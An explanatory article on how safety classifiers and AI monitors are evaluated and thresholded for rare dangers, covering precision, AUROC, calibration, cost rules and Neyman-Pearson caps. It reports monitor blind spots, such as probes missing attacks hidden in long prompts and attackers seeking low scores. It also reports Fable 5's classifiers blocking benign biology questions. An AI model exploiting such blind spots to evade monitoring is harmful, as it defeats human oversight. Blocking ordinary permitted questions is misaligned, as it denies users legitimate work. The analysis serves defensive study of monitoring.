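# Average accuracy and the detection of rare dangers in safety classifiers and monitors

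## How a safety classifier works and what average scores hide

A safety classifier is a model that scores an input, an output or a whole conversation for danger. Companies that run chat assistants use these classifiers to catch requests for help with weapons or cyber attacks, or signs that a user may be suicidal. A monitor is one or more safety classifiers applied to a model or platform while it is in use. Dangerous cases may turn up only once in many thousands of conversations, and some kinds of danger are rarer still. Yet developers often compare classifiers by scores that average over many cases. Regularization (any training method that limits how closely a model fits individual examples), averaging and majority voting can all raise those scores. Whether they also help with the rarest and most serious cases depends on how they affect the classifier's ranking of cases.

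### The main kinds of classifier

A fine-tuned guard model is a language model that developers train further, on labelled examples, to issue safety verdicts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, built at Meta. The model takes a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the verdict is "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories. To choose each word, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to get a classifier score from these logits, which is to take only those of the two label words and convert them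 into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of "unsafe" is the score. Later guard models such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard follow the same template, according to the overview in *Opir* (2026).

A language model can be prompted to act as a classifier without special training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) combined each user request with a fixed detection prompt, sent both to one of Google's Gemini models and took the verdict from its reply. This method gives only a yes or no, with no score to adjust. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) combines training with prompting. OpenAI fine-tuned it to read any written policy a developer supplies and reason to a verdict, whereas an ordinary trained classifier is not given the policy and must infer it from labelled examples. OpenAI found that classifiers trained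 on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the policy-reading model, which also needs more time and computing power.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model already computes as it processes text. Probes therefore need little extra computation, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted model.

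An anomaly detector flags behaviour that departs from a model of what is normal. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes its use against computer break-ins, where the warning signs include activity at odd hours and abnormal volumes of data. It can detect an attack that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag unusual behaviour that is harmless and miss an attack that looks normal.

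Where a classifier produces a score, its operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores above it.

### The basic measures

As a running example, suppose a platform handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which are dangerous. Its classifier flags 80 of those 100 and 0.1% of the harmless conversations.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
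| Base rate | Share of all cases that are dangerous | 0.001% |
| Recall | Share of dangerous cases that the classifier flags | 80% |
| Miss rate | One minus recall | 20% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the classifier flags | 0.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are dangerous | 0.8% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the classifier gets right | 99.90% |

A classifier that flags nothing would be 99.999% accurate, since it errs on only 100 conversations in 10 million. The classifier in the table errs on about 10,020, so it is less accurate, even though it finds 80 dangerous conversations a day. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when most records in a test of AI agents are harmless, correct verdicts on them keep accuracy high despite substantial missed risk.

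The figures in the example are realistic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic set thresholds so that their classifiers flagged 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates are 50 and 10 times the base rate in the example, but they cover broad categories and count messages rather than conversations.

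### Why most flags are false

Precision is low in the example because the harmless conversations are so numerous. The classifier flags only one in a thousand of them, but that makes about 10,000 false flags for 80 true ones. In general, with base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses this formula to restate test results at the base rate of a real deployment. The correction can be very large. In the data that Inan and colleagues collected for Llama Guard, 48% of the examples were unsafe. At that base rate, the example classifier would have a precision of 99.9%, compared with 0.8% on the platform at the same recall and false positive rate.

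Axelsson brought the argument into computer security with the example of a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than the detection rate does, and expected a security officer who receives mostly false alarms to start ignoring them all. Axelsson acknowledged that the rates were assumptions, and the officer's behaviour was a guess, but the arithmetic holds for any detector of rare events.

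On the platform too, precision depends more on the false positive rate than on recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate, with recall still at 80%, would raise it to 7.4%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violent crime, expresses the requirement as a ratio of recall to false positive rate. For half of all flags to be right, that ratio must equal the number of harmless cases per dangerous case. The platform would need a ratio of about 100,000, and its classifier's ratio is 800. This requirement applies to any model architecture. A flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still be worth having if it only sends a conversation to a second check, but few operators would accept that error rate for a flag that cuts the user off.

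### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers often sum up a classifier with the AUROC, a single number that requires no threshold. It is the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate because it compares one dangerous case with one harmless case at a time. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Among 100,000 interactions with a base rate of 1%, it stops 900 attacks and interrupts 990 harmless exchanges, a precision of 47.6%. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision falls to about 8%, although its AUROC is unchanged.

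AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, including those that are impractical to use. Suppose a classifier scores all 100 dangerous conversations just above 99% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, but 100,000 harmless conversations score higher than any dangerous one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the platform therefore detects none of the dangerous conversations.

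Real judges show a similar gap. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested 23 of them on 132 instructions to AI agents. One model, Gemma-2-9B, had an AUROC of 0.81 but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions when its threshold was calibrated to miss at most a tenth of violations. The sample contained only 35 violations, which forces the calibration to err on the side of blocking, so the 78% probably overstates how many harmless instructions the model must block to meet that target. This does not affect Ray's recommendation to report the miss rate and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, because AUROC does not determine either.

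### Calibration without detection

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 30% of the conversations it scores at 0.3 are dangerous. Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. They used expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The best model on user prompts had an average error of 14.4%, and most of the models were overconfident. A model can classify well and still be badly calibrated. On prompts disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards), WildGuard had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

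The opposite combination, good calibration with poor detection, is more misleading when dangers are rare. Exactly 1 in 100,000 conversations on the platform is dangerous, so a classifier that scores every conversation 0.00001 is perfectly calibrated. But it can't pick out the dangerous ones, because any threshold flags either every conversation or none.

Weather forecasters have a tool that separates these two properties. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a dangerous case and 0 for a harmless one, so lower is better. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a split that goes back to Murphy in 1973:

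Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To see where the terms come from, sort the cases into groups by score. Group k holds a share wₖ of all cases, carries the score pₖ, and contains a fraction qₖ of dangerous cases. The average squared error within the group is

qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ),

as the derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows. Averaged over the groups, (pₖ − qₖ)² is the reliability term. It is a penalty for bad calibration, and zero is ideal. The remainder, qₖ(1 − qₖ), averages to π(1 − π) minus the sum of wₖ(qₖ − π)². The quantity π(1 − π) is the uncertainty, which depends on the base rate alone. The sum is the resolution: it measures how far the groups differ from one another in actual danger, and so how well the scores separate cases.

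A constant score has zero resolution. On the platform its Brier score is 0.00001, which is very close to the perfect score of zero only because danger is so rare. If the classifier that finds 80 of the 100 dangerous conversations assigns correct probabilities, 0.8% to everything it flags and 0.0002% to the rest, its Brier score is about 0.6% better than the constant's. A developer who watched only this average could easily mistake the gain for noise. The problem extends beyond the Brier score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that all strictly proper scores can be split in the same way. These are measures whose expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true probability, and they include cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers.

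### Recall is an average too

Recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids these problems, but it still combines every kind of danger into one figure. Suppose 90 of the platform's 100 dangerous conversations are of a common kind and 10 are of a rare kind. A classifier that catches all of the common kind and none of the rare kind has a recall of 90%, the same as one that catches 90% of each. AUROC also obscures this difference. If the 90 common cases score higher than every harmless conversation and the 10 rare ones score like typical harmless conversations, the AUROC is 0.95.

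Test data can make such a failure almost invisible. The Llama Guard data contain 3,915 prompts about planning crimes and 89 about suicide and self-harm. A model that missed all 89 would lose 1.3 percentage points of overall recall.

Kramár and colleagues provide measurements from cyber attack detection. They summarize performance as a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. The table shows this average alongside the miss rates for attacks in short prompts and for attacks hidden in very long prompts, which are mostly computer code.

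| Classifier | Weighted error | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 2.64% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Plain attention probe | 3.53% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 11.37% | 55.41% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 13.69% | 99.13% |

The two attention probes differ by less than one percentage point in average error, yet one of them misses almost nine in ten of the long attacks. A probe can therefore have a good average and still fail almost completely on one kind of attack. The researchers built the long prompts artificially, so the figures do not measure how often such attacks occur in practice.

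The important measure is therefore tail sensitivity, meaning recall on rare and severe kinds of danger at a false positive rate low enough for practical use. It is hard to measure because the relevant cases are few and often hard to recognize. OpenAI noted in May 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation.

### Moving the threshold and changing the order

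A classifier may miss many cases of one kind of danger because its threshold is too high or because it scores too many harmless cases above the dangerous ones. The plain attention probe flagged 0.0% of harmless long prompts, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the attacks it missed. The two problems need different remedies, so it matters which one a technique affects.

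Temperature scaling, a standard repair for bad calibration, multiplies every logit by the same positive number. Guo and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), found it the simplest repair and often the most effective. It affects detection only through the threshold. Suppose a classifier has two classes, safe and unsafe, and scaling halves its logits. A conversation that scored 0.98 now scores 0.88, so a threshold of 0.95 no longer catches it. If the operator leaves the threshold alone, the classifier misses more unsafe conversations. But all the scores have moved along the same curve, so lowering the threshold to 0.81 flags exactly the same conversations as before.

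This guarantee is limited, because temperature scaling can change the order of different inputs when there are several classes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it never changes which class ranks first for a given input. But *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which it reverses the order of two images. Image A has a top probability of 0.45 and image B has 0.40, but at a temperature of 0.3 these become 0.59 and 0.77, because the result depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. An operator who ranks conversations by one of several categories therefore cannot assume that temperature scaling will preserve their order.

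Forecasting researchers make the same distinction. In a guide to forecast verification, Zhu and Ebert explain that adjusting forecasts to match observed frequencies can always fix their reliability but cannot improve their resolution.

Averaging can also do damage by changing the order of the scores. Suppose a specialized detector gives the ten rare cases a score of 0.97, while 10,000 harmless conversations a day score above 0.95. With the threshold at 0.95, the platform catches all ten. The developers then average this score with those of two general detectors, each of which gives the rare cases 0.10, so their average is 0.39. If 500,000 harmless conversations a day average more than 0.39, any threshold low enough to catch the ten also flags all of those. Any threshold that keeps false flags near 10,000 misses all ten. Ray states the general limit that no rule or wrapper using only the same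 information can beat the best trade-off between misses and false alarms that the information allows. If the platform keeps only the average, it loses the specialized detector's warning and can't recover it by changing the threshold.

Regularization can reorder cases by pulling the score of an unusual dangerous example towards those of the harmless examples it resembles. Pooling, which combines scores from parts of one input into a single score, can rank a long conversation with one dangerous passage below a short one that is mildly suspicious throughout. In a majority vote, one detector's alarm has no effect if the others don't flag the input. But reordering is also the only way a classifier can get better at separating cases, and averaging often helps because it lowers the scores of harmless conversations that one detector scored high through random error.

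An operator can check the effect of a change by setting the threshold so that the number of flags is the same before and after, then comparing the two lists of flagged items. Temperature scaling of a two-class score does not change the list. The averaging in the example removes the ten rare cases from it, but overall recall could still rise if the average catches more than ten additional common cases.

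## Setting the alarm threshold

However well a classifier ranks conversations, its operator still has to decide how far down the ranking to flag. Flagging further down catches more dangerous conversations but raises more false alarms. The operator can assign a weight to each kind of error and minimize the weighted total, or cap one error rate and make the other as low as possible.

### The cost rule

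Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a particular conversation is dangerous. Flagging the conversation is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)C_FP. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is dangerous, at an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, and the operator should flag a conversation that has a 99.99% chance of being harmless.

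Each day on the example platform, the classifier flags 80 of the 100 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. A flagged conversation has a 0.8% chance of being dangerous, which is 80 times the threshold. An unflagged one has a 0.0002% chance, which is a fiftieth of the threshold. With this threshold, the flags are well worth raising, even though more than 99% of them are false.

The rule applies to each conversation, so some flags may not be worth raising even when the average number of false alarms per catch is acceptable. Suppose an operator will accept up to 10,000 false alarms to catch one dangerous conversation, and lowers the threshold until the classifier catches all 100 dangerous conversations and raises 500,000 false alarms. The average is 5,000 false alarms per catch, which is within the limit. But the last 20 catches added 490,000 false alarms, or 24,500 each, so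 the operator should have stopped lowering the threshold earlier.

Giving all misses the same weight also treats every danger as equally bad. If the classifier estimates a separate probability pₖ for each kind of danger, and a miss of that kind does harm Cₖ, the operator should flag when the sum of pₖCₖ exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm. Suppose a conversation has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a minor fraud, and missing one is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. The expected harm of letting it through equals half a false alarm, so it passes. Another conversation has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of involving a biological weapon, but missing that is as bad as a million false alarms. The expected harm of letting it through equals 10 false alarms, so the operator should flag it. If every miss counted as 10,000 false alarms, both would pass.

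### Why average calibration is a poor guide

The cost rule needs accurate probabilities near the threshold, but raw scores are rarely accurate there, because developers usually train on data in which danger is far more common than it is in use. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on data like Llama Guard's, 48% of it unsafe, and is then used on a platform where one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that the platform's dangerous and harmless conversations resemble the two classes in the data. The odds of danger are 48 to 52 in the data and 1 to 99,999 on the platform, so the operator must convert each score to odds and divide by about 92,000. A score of 0.90 then becomes a probability of about 0.0001. If the operator skipped this correction and set the threshold at a score of 0.0001, the classifier would flag conversations with about a one in a billion chance of being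 dangerous.

Expected calibration error barely reflects errors in this region, because it weights each group of scores by the number of cases in it, and almost all cases are plainly harmless. Suppose the platform's classifier gives 50,000 conversations a probability of 0.00002, well below the threshold, when 50 of them are dangerous. Their true rate is 0.001, ten times the threshold. If the classifier is exactly right about the other 9.95 million conversations, its calibration error is 0.005 × 0.00098, or about 0.0005 percentage points. This error is close to zero even though the classifier misses half of the dangerous conversations on the platform.

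Sorting scores into bins can also hide the mistake. With ten equal bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1, a thousand times the threshold of 0.0001, so overestimates and underestimates within it can cancel out. A useful check needs many cases scored close to the threshold, because 100,000 conversations with a true probability of 0.0001 contain only about ten dangerous ones.

### Capping one error rate

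In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out an alternative that doesn't require the operator to know the base rate or how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The operator caps one error rate and minimizes the other. To cap the false positive rate at 0.1%, for instance, the operator scores a large sample of harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the score that only one in a thousand of them exceeds. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds this way, while Ray capped the miss rate.

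Neyman and Pearson proved which flagging rule is best under such a cap. For each case x, compute the likelihood ratio

L(x) = P(x | dangerous) / P(x | harmless),

which is how many times more often such a case turns up among dangerous conversations than among harmless ones. Among all rules that keep the false positive rate within the cap, the one with the highest recall flags the cases with the largest ratios. The cost rule flags cases in the same order. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case is dangerous are L(x) times π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate, so the cost rule amounts to flagging when

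L(x) > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π)/π.

On the platform, with a miss priced at 10,000 false alarms, the right-hand side is about 10.

The two approaches respond differently when the base rate changes. If a wave of attacks makes danger ten times as common, the cost rule lowers the required ratio from 10 to about 1, and the classifier flags far more. A cap on the false positive rate does not change the threshold. That is a drawback if the wave is real, but it protects an operator who has misjudged the base rate, which is easy to do with rare events. A cap also suits an operator whose reviewers can read only a fixed number of flags a day.

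Setting a cap implies a judgment about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, even if nobody states it. If the least suspicious cases flagged under a 0.1% cap have a likelihood ratio of 100, the operator is in effect treating one miss as being as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and might not accept that figure if asked. A classifier can meet a cap on the overall miss rate and still miss every case of a rare danger, so the operator has to cap the miss rate for each kind of danger separately.

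### Weights on error rates

Developers often choose a threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates, and the weights are easy to misread. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their cyber attack probes at Google DeepMind like this. They gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to each miss rate, and 2 to the false positive rate on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The validation data on which they chose the threshold contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks. With f for the false positive rate and m for the miss rate, the quantity they minimized was therefore

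(50f + 5m) / 55.

The formula gives the false alarm rate f ten times the weight of the miss rate m, but a single miss still counts far more than a single false alarm because the two rates are computed over groups of very different sizes. On the platform, one extra miss raises m by 1/100 and adds 0.05 to the top line of the formula. One extra false alarm raises f by about one ten-millionth and adds 0.000005. One miss therefore counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms, the same ratio as in the cost rule example. The formula's best threshold flags cases with a likelihood ratio above 10.

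The implied price depends on the base rate:

| Base rate | False alarms per miss, weights 50 and 5 | Weights 50 and 1 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

Kramár and colleagues say they chose their weights because attacks are rare and because they want to flag ordinary prompts almost never. They do not give a base rate, so readers can't tell from the weights alone how bad they consider a miss.

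The researchers had first tried a weight of 1 on misses, which produced "extremely high false negative rates". The type of probe they later selected missed 16.7% of short attacks at that weight and flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts. With a weight of 5, it missed 8.6% and flagged 0.7%. At those rates, the example platform would catch about 8 more attacks a day but raise 49,000 more false alarms, or roughly 6,000 for each extra attack caught. The table implies that this is acceptable if a missed attack is considered as bad as 10,000 false alarms, but not if it is considered as bad as 2,000. The threshold may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers also used the weighted error to pick the best of 100 training runs, and the two weightings may have picked different ones.

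The low weight on hard negatives can mislead in the same way. It doesn't affect the threshold, because the validation data include no hard negatives, but it does affect the score the researchers use to compare classifiers. If harmless security questions make up less than about 4% of harmless traffic, a weight of 2 on their false-alarm rate makes each false alarm on such a question count more than a false alarm on an ordinary prompt.

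Kramár and colleagues also tried strict cutoffs on the false positive rate, in the spirit of Neyman and Pearson, but abandoned them as too confusing because the measure jumped at the cutoff. In an early automated search for better probe designs, they used a third method and judged each design by its largest weighted error. They multiplied the false positive rate on ordinary traffic by 200 and each miss rate by 4. A design that misses 90% of long attacks then scores at least 3.6, however well it does on everything else. This is an advantage over a weighted average for rare dangers, but reducing any error other than the largest does not improve a design's score.

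### The Youden index and the lowest-scoring example

A common default in medical testing and machine learning is the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. This is the same as minimizing f + m, the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate, so the two rates get equal weight. One miss then counts as much as one false alarm in a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, but as much as 100,000 false alarms at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. An operator who carries the threshold over from a balanced test set may get far more flags than intended.

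A method that looks more cautious is to set the threshold at the lowest score among the known harmful examples, so that the classifier flags all of them. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They trained three classifiers for toxic content, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and set both thresholds using 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. The counts of flagged records below are calculated from the recall and precision they report.

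| Classifier | Youden threshold | Harmful / harmless flagged | Lowest-score threshold | Harmful / harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 / 6 | 0.13 | 100 / 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 / 25 | 0.15 | 100 / 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 / 3 | 0.80 | 100 / 3 |

At the lower threshold, BERT catches 14 more harmful records and flags 53 more harmless ones. If these rates held on the platform, BERT would flag 5.9 million harmless conversations a day, compared with 600,000 at the higher threshold.

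In return, the operator gets perfect recall on 100 records that the developers already had. The threshold guarantees this for any classifier, good or bad, so the result is no evidence about other records. Even a new harmful record from exactly the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all 100 of the old ones. Records that involve a new kind of danger, or that come from an attacker trying to get a low score, can score below them far more often.

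Kezins and colleagues showed this with their own data. When they scored 10,000 harmful examples from the same dataset, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below the thresholds that had given perfect recall. At its threshold of 0.80, the Llama classifier had flagged every harmful record with only three false alarms. To catch its lowest-scoring example among the 10,000, the threshold would have to fall to 0.003, and the number of false alarms at that level is unknown. The method also lets a single record determine the threshold, even if a labeller marked that record as harmful by mistake and the classifier was correct to give it a very low score.

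The researchers also looked for guarantees that cover more than individual examples. They drew multidimensional boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of the 10,000 harmful examples and calculated the lowest possible score inside each box. For every classifier and both thresholds, every box contained a point that scored too low, so none could be certified. They then fitted bell-shaped distributions to the same representations and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. For BERT, the share was 55% at the Youden threshold and 100%, to two decimal places, at the lower threshold of 0.13. But the 100% applies to the fitted distribution, and at least one of the real examples used to fit it scores 0.070, so the classifier misses it even at the lower threshold.

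### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Companies rarely publish how they weigh missed dangers against false alarms when setting thresholds, but how much they are willing to annoy users gives some idea. Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fires, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The company said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic product executive Dianne Penn acknowledged that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model.

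Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In a later account of its cybersecurity rules, the company sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The classifiers should block prohibited uses and "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits. They also block a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", such as scanning publicly accessible systems, so that fewer high-risk requests get through.

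Under the cost rule, a wide margin means a low threshold, and the company gives two reasons for it. It says the harm from misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which raises C_FN. The fallback lowers C_FP, because a user who gets an answer from a weaker model loses less than one who gets a refusal. If a fallback does a tenth of the harm of a refusal, the classifier should fire at a probability about ten times lower.

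The figure of 5% of sessions is an average, and the false alarms were spread very unevenly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from independent testers. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported that the model refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. A developer who watched only the overall score would have concluded that the classifiers barely affected users.

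Simple questions also triggered the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" caused a switch to the weaker model, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The exact rates mean little because the test had only 15 questions per subject and covered a single point in time. But the pattern fits the other reports and suggests that the biology classifier was reacting more to a question's subject than to its danger.

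Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, added detailed exemptions for harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

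### Whether recall held

Raising a threshold can never improve recall. If Anthropic had cut 85% of the fallbacks only by raising its threshold, it would have let through every dangerous request that scored between the old threshold and the new one. Retraining, however, changes how the classifier ranks requests. A classifier that has learned to tell a coursework question from a weapons question can stop flagging the first and still flag the second, so it is quite possible that recall held.

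The published evidence doesn't show what share of dangerous requests the new classifier catches. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses, but gives no recall figure. Readers can't infer recall from the drop in fallbacks, because dangerous requests are too rare to noticeably affect the total. If there were 100,000 biology fallbacks a day, ten of them dangerous, an 85% cut would leave about 15,000, and that total would look practically the same whether it included all ten or none.

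There is more evidence on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, dated September 1, reports that the classifiers flagged essentially every harmful example in a test spanning the prohibited and high-risk groups. They also blocked far less harmless defensive coding than Fable 5's had. The two versions were about equally hard to get past for an automated attacker that could adapt to being blocked. Together, these results make it unlikely that recall fell much on known kinds of cyber misuse.

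The test results are weaker evidence about rare kinds of danger. If a classifier already catches everything in a test, that test can't show whether a new version is slightly better or worse at harder cases. Part of the drop in blocked requests also came from Fable 5.1 permitting users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, rather than from the classifier recognizing danger more accurately. For biology, Anthropic says only that Fable 5.1 has the same safeguards as Fable 5. So the company has shown that it greatly reduced false alarms in biology, but it has only stated, without giving a number, that the classifier still catches what it should.

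### Meta's choice of fewer false alarms

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would require much higher confidence before its automated systems removed anything. The systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would generally wait for a user to report a post. It said that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

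The cost rule can justify both companies' thresholds. Wrongly deleting a post harms a user more than sending a harmless question to a weaker model, and leaving an insult up does less harm than giving help with a weapon. Both differences justify a higher threshold at Meta. Meta also kept automated searches for the severe categories, so it used different thresholds for different dangers. Under the rule, thresholds should differ in this way when some misses do more harm than others.

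In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, stayed about the same for most categories. But on Facebook it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% for bullying and harassment, and from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% for violent and graphic content. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a surge of such posts in March, but said its effort to reduce mistakes had contributed to the rise in violent content. In its report for the third quarter, it said the precision of its removals was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

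The small rises in prevalence are what one would expect from higher thresholds, but they don't measure the change in recall, because prevalence also depends on how much violating content people post and how widely it spreads. The figures also cover fairly common violations. A category that accounts for one view in a million could double without visibly changing figures that Meta rounds to a hundredth of a percent.

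## Training on rare dangerous examples

Training determines how a classifier ranks examples, and moving the threshold changes only how far down that ranking it flags. Most training methods minimize an average error over all the examples. If a developer has thousands of examples of a common danger and five of a rare one, a method can lower the average while making the rare danger harder to detect.

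### How a penalty weakens rare cues

Many training methods add a penalty on large weights, so that the model relies less on patterns that may be coincidences. Ridge regression is the simplest example. Suppose every training conversation contains exactly one of many yes/no cues, such as a particular phrase, and its label is 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. The model gives each cue a weight b, which becomes the score of any conversation that contains it. For a cue that appears n times, with labels y₁ to yₙ, ridge regression picks the b that minimizes

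Σ(yᵢ − b)² + λb²,

where λ is the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = n / (n + λ) × (average label).

With a penalty of 10, a cue seen 10,000 times keeps 99.9% of its estimated weight, while one seen 5 times keeps 33%. The evidence grows each time a cue is seen but the penalty is fixed, so the penalty hardly affects common cues.

The penalty can reverse the order of the scores. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain a common phrase and half of them are dangerous, while five contain a rare phrase and all five are dangerous. Without the penalty, the rare phrase scores 1 and the common one scores 0.5. The penalty lowers the rare phrase's score to 0.33 but leaves the common one's at almost 0.5. Any threshold low enough to catch the rare phrase then also flags every conversation with the common one.

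The penalty also prevents many false alarms. Suppose a fifth of the training examples are dangerous, and 100,000 cues unrelated to danger appear five times each. By chance, about 32 of them appear only in dangerous examples. An unpenalized model gives each of these the top score of 1, the same as the real warning sign. The penalty cuts all 33 scores to 0.33, because the formula depends only on how often a cue appears and what its labels were.

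On average, the penalty improves the estimate for most rare cues. If a cue's true weight is β and the labels vary around it with variance σ², shrinking reduces the expected squared error when

β² < σ²(2/λ + 1/n).

For a cue seen five times, a penalty of 10 helps if fewer than about 29% of the conversations containing the cue are dangerous. The penalty therefore helps with most rare cues, which are harmless or nearly so, but makes results worse for the few that are strong signs of danger.

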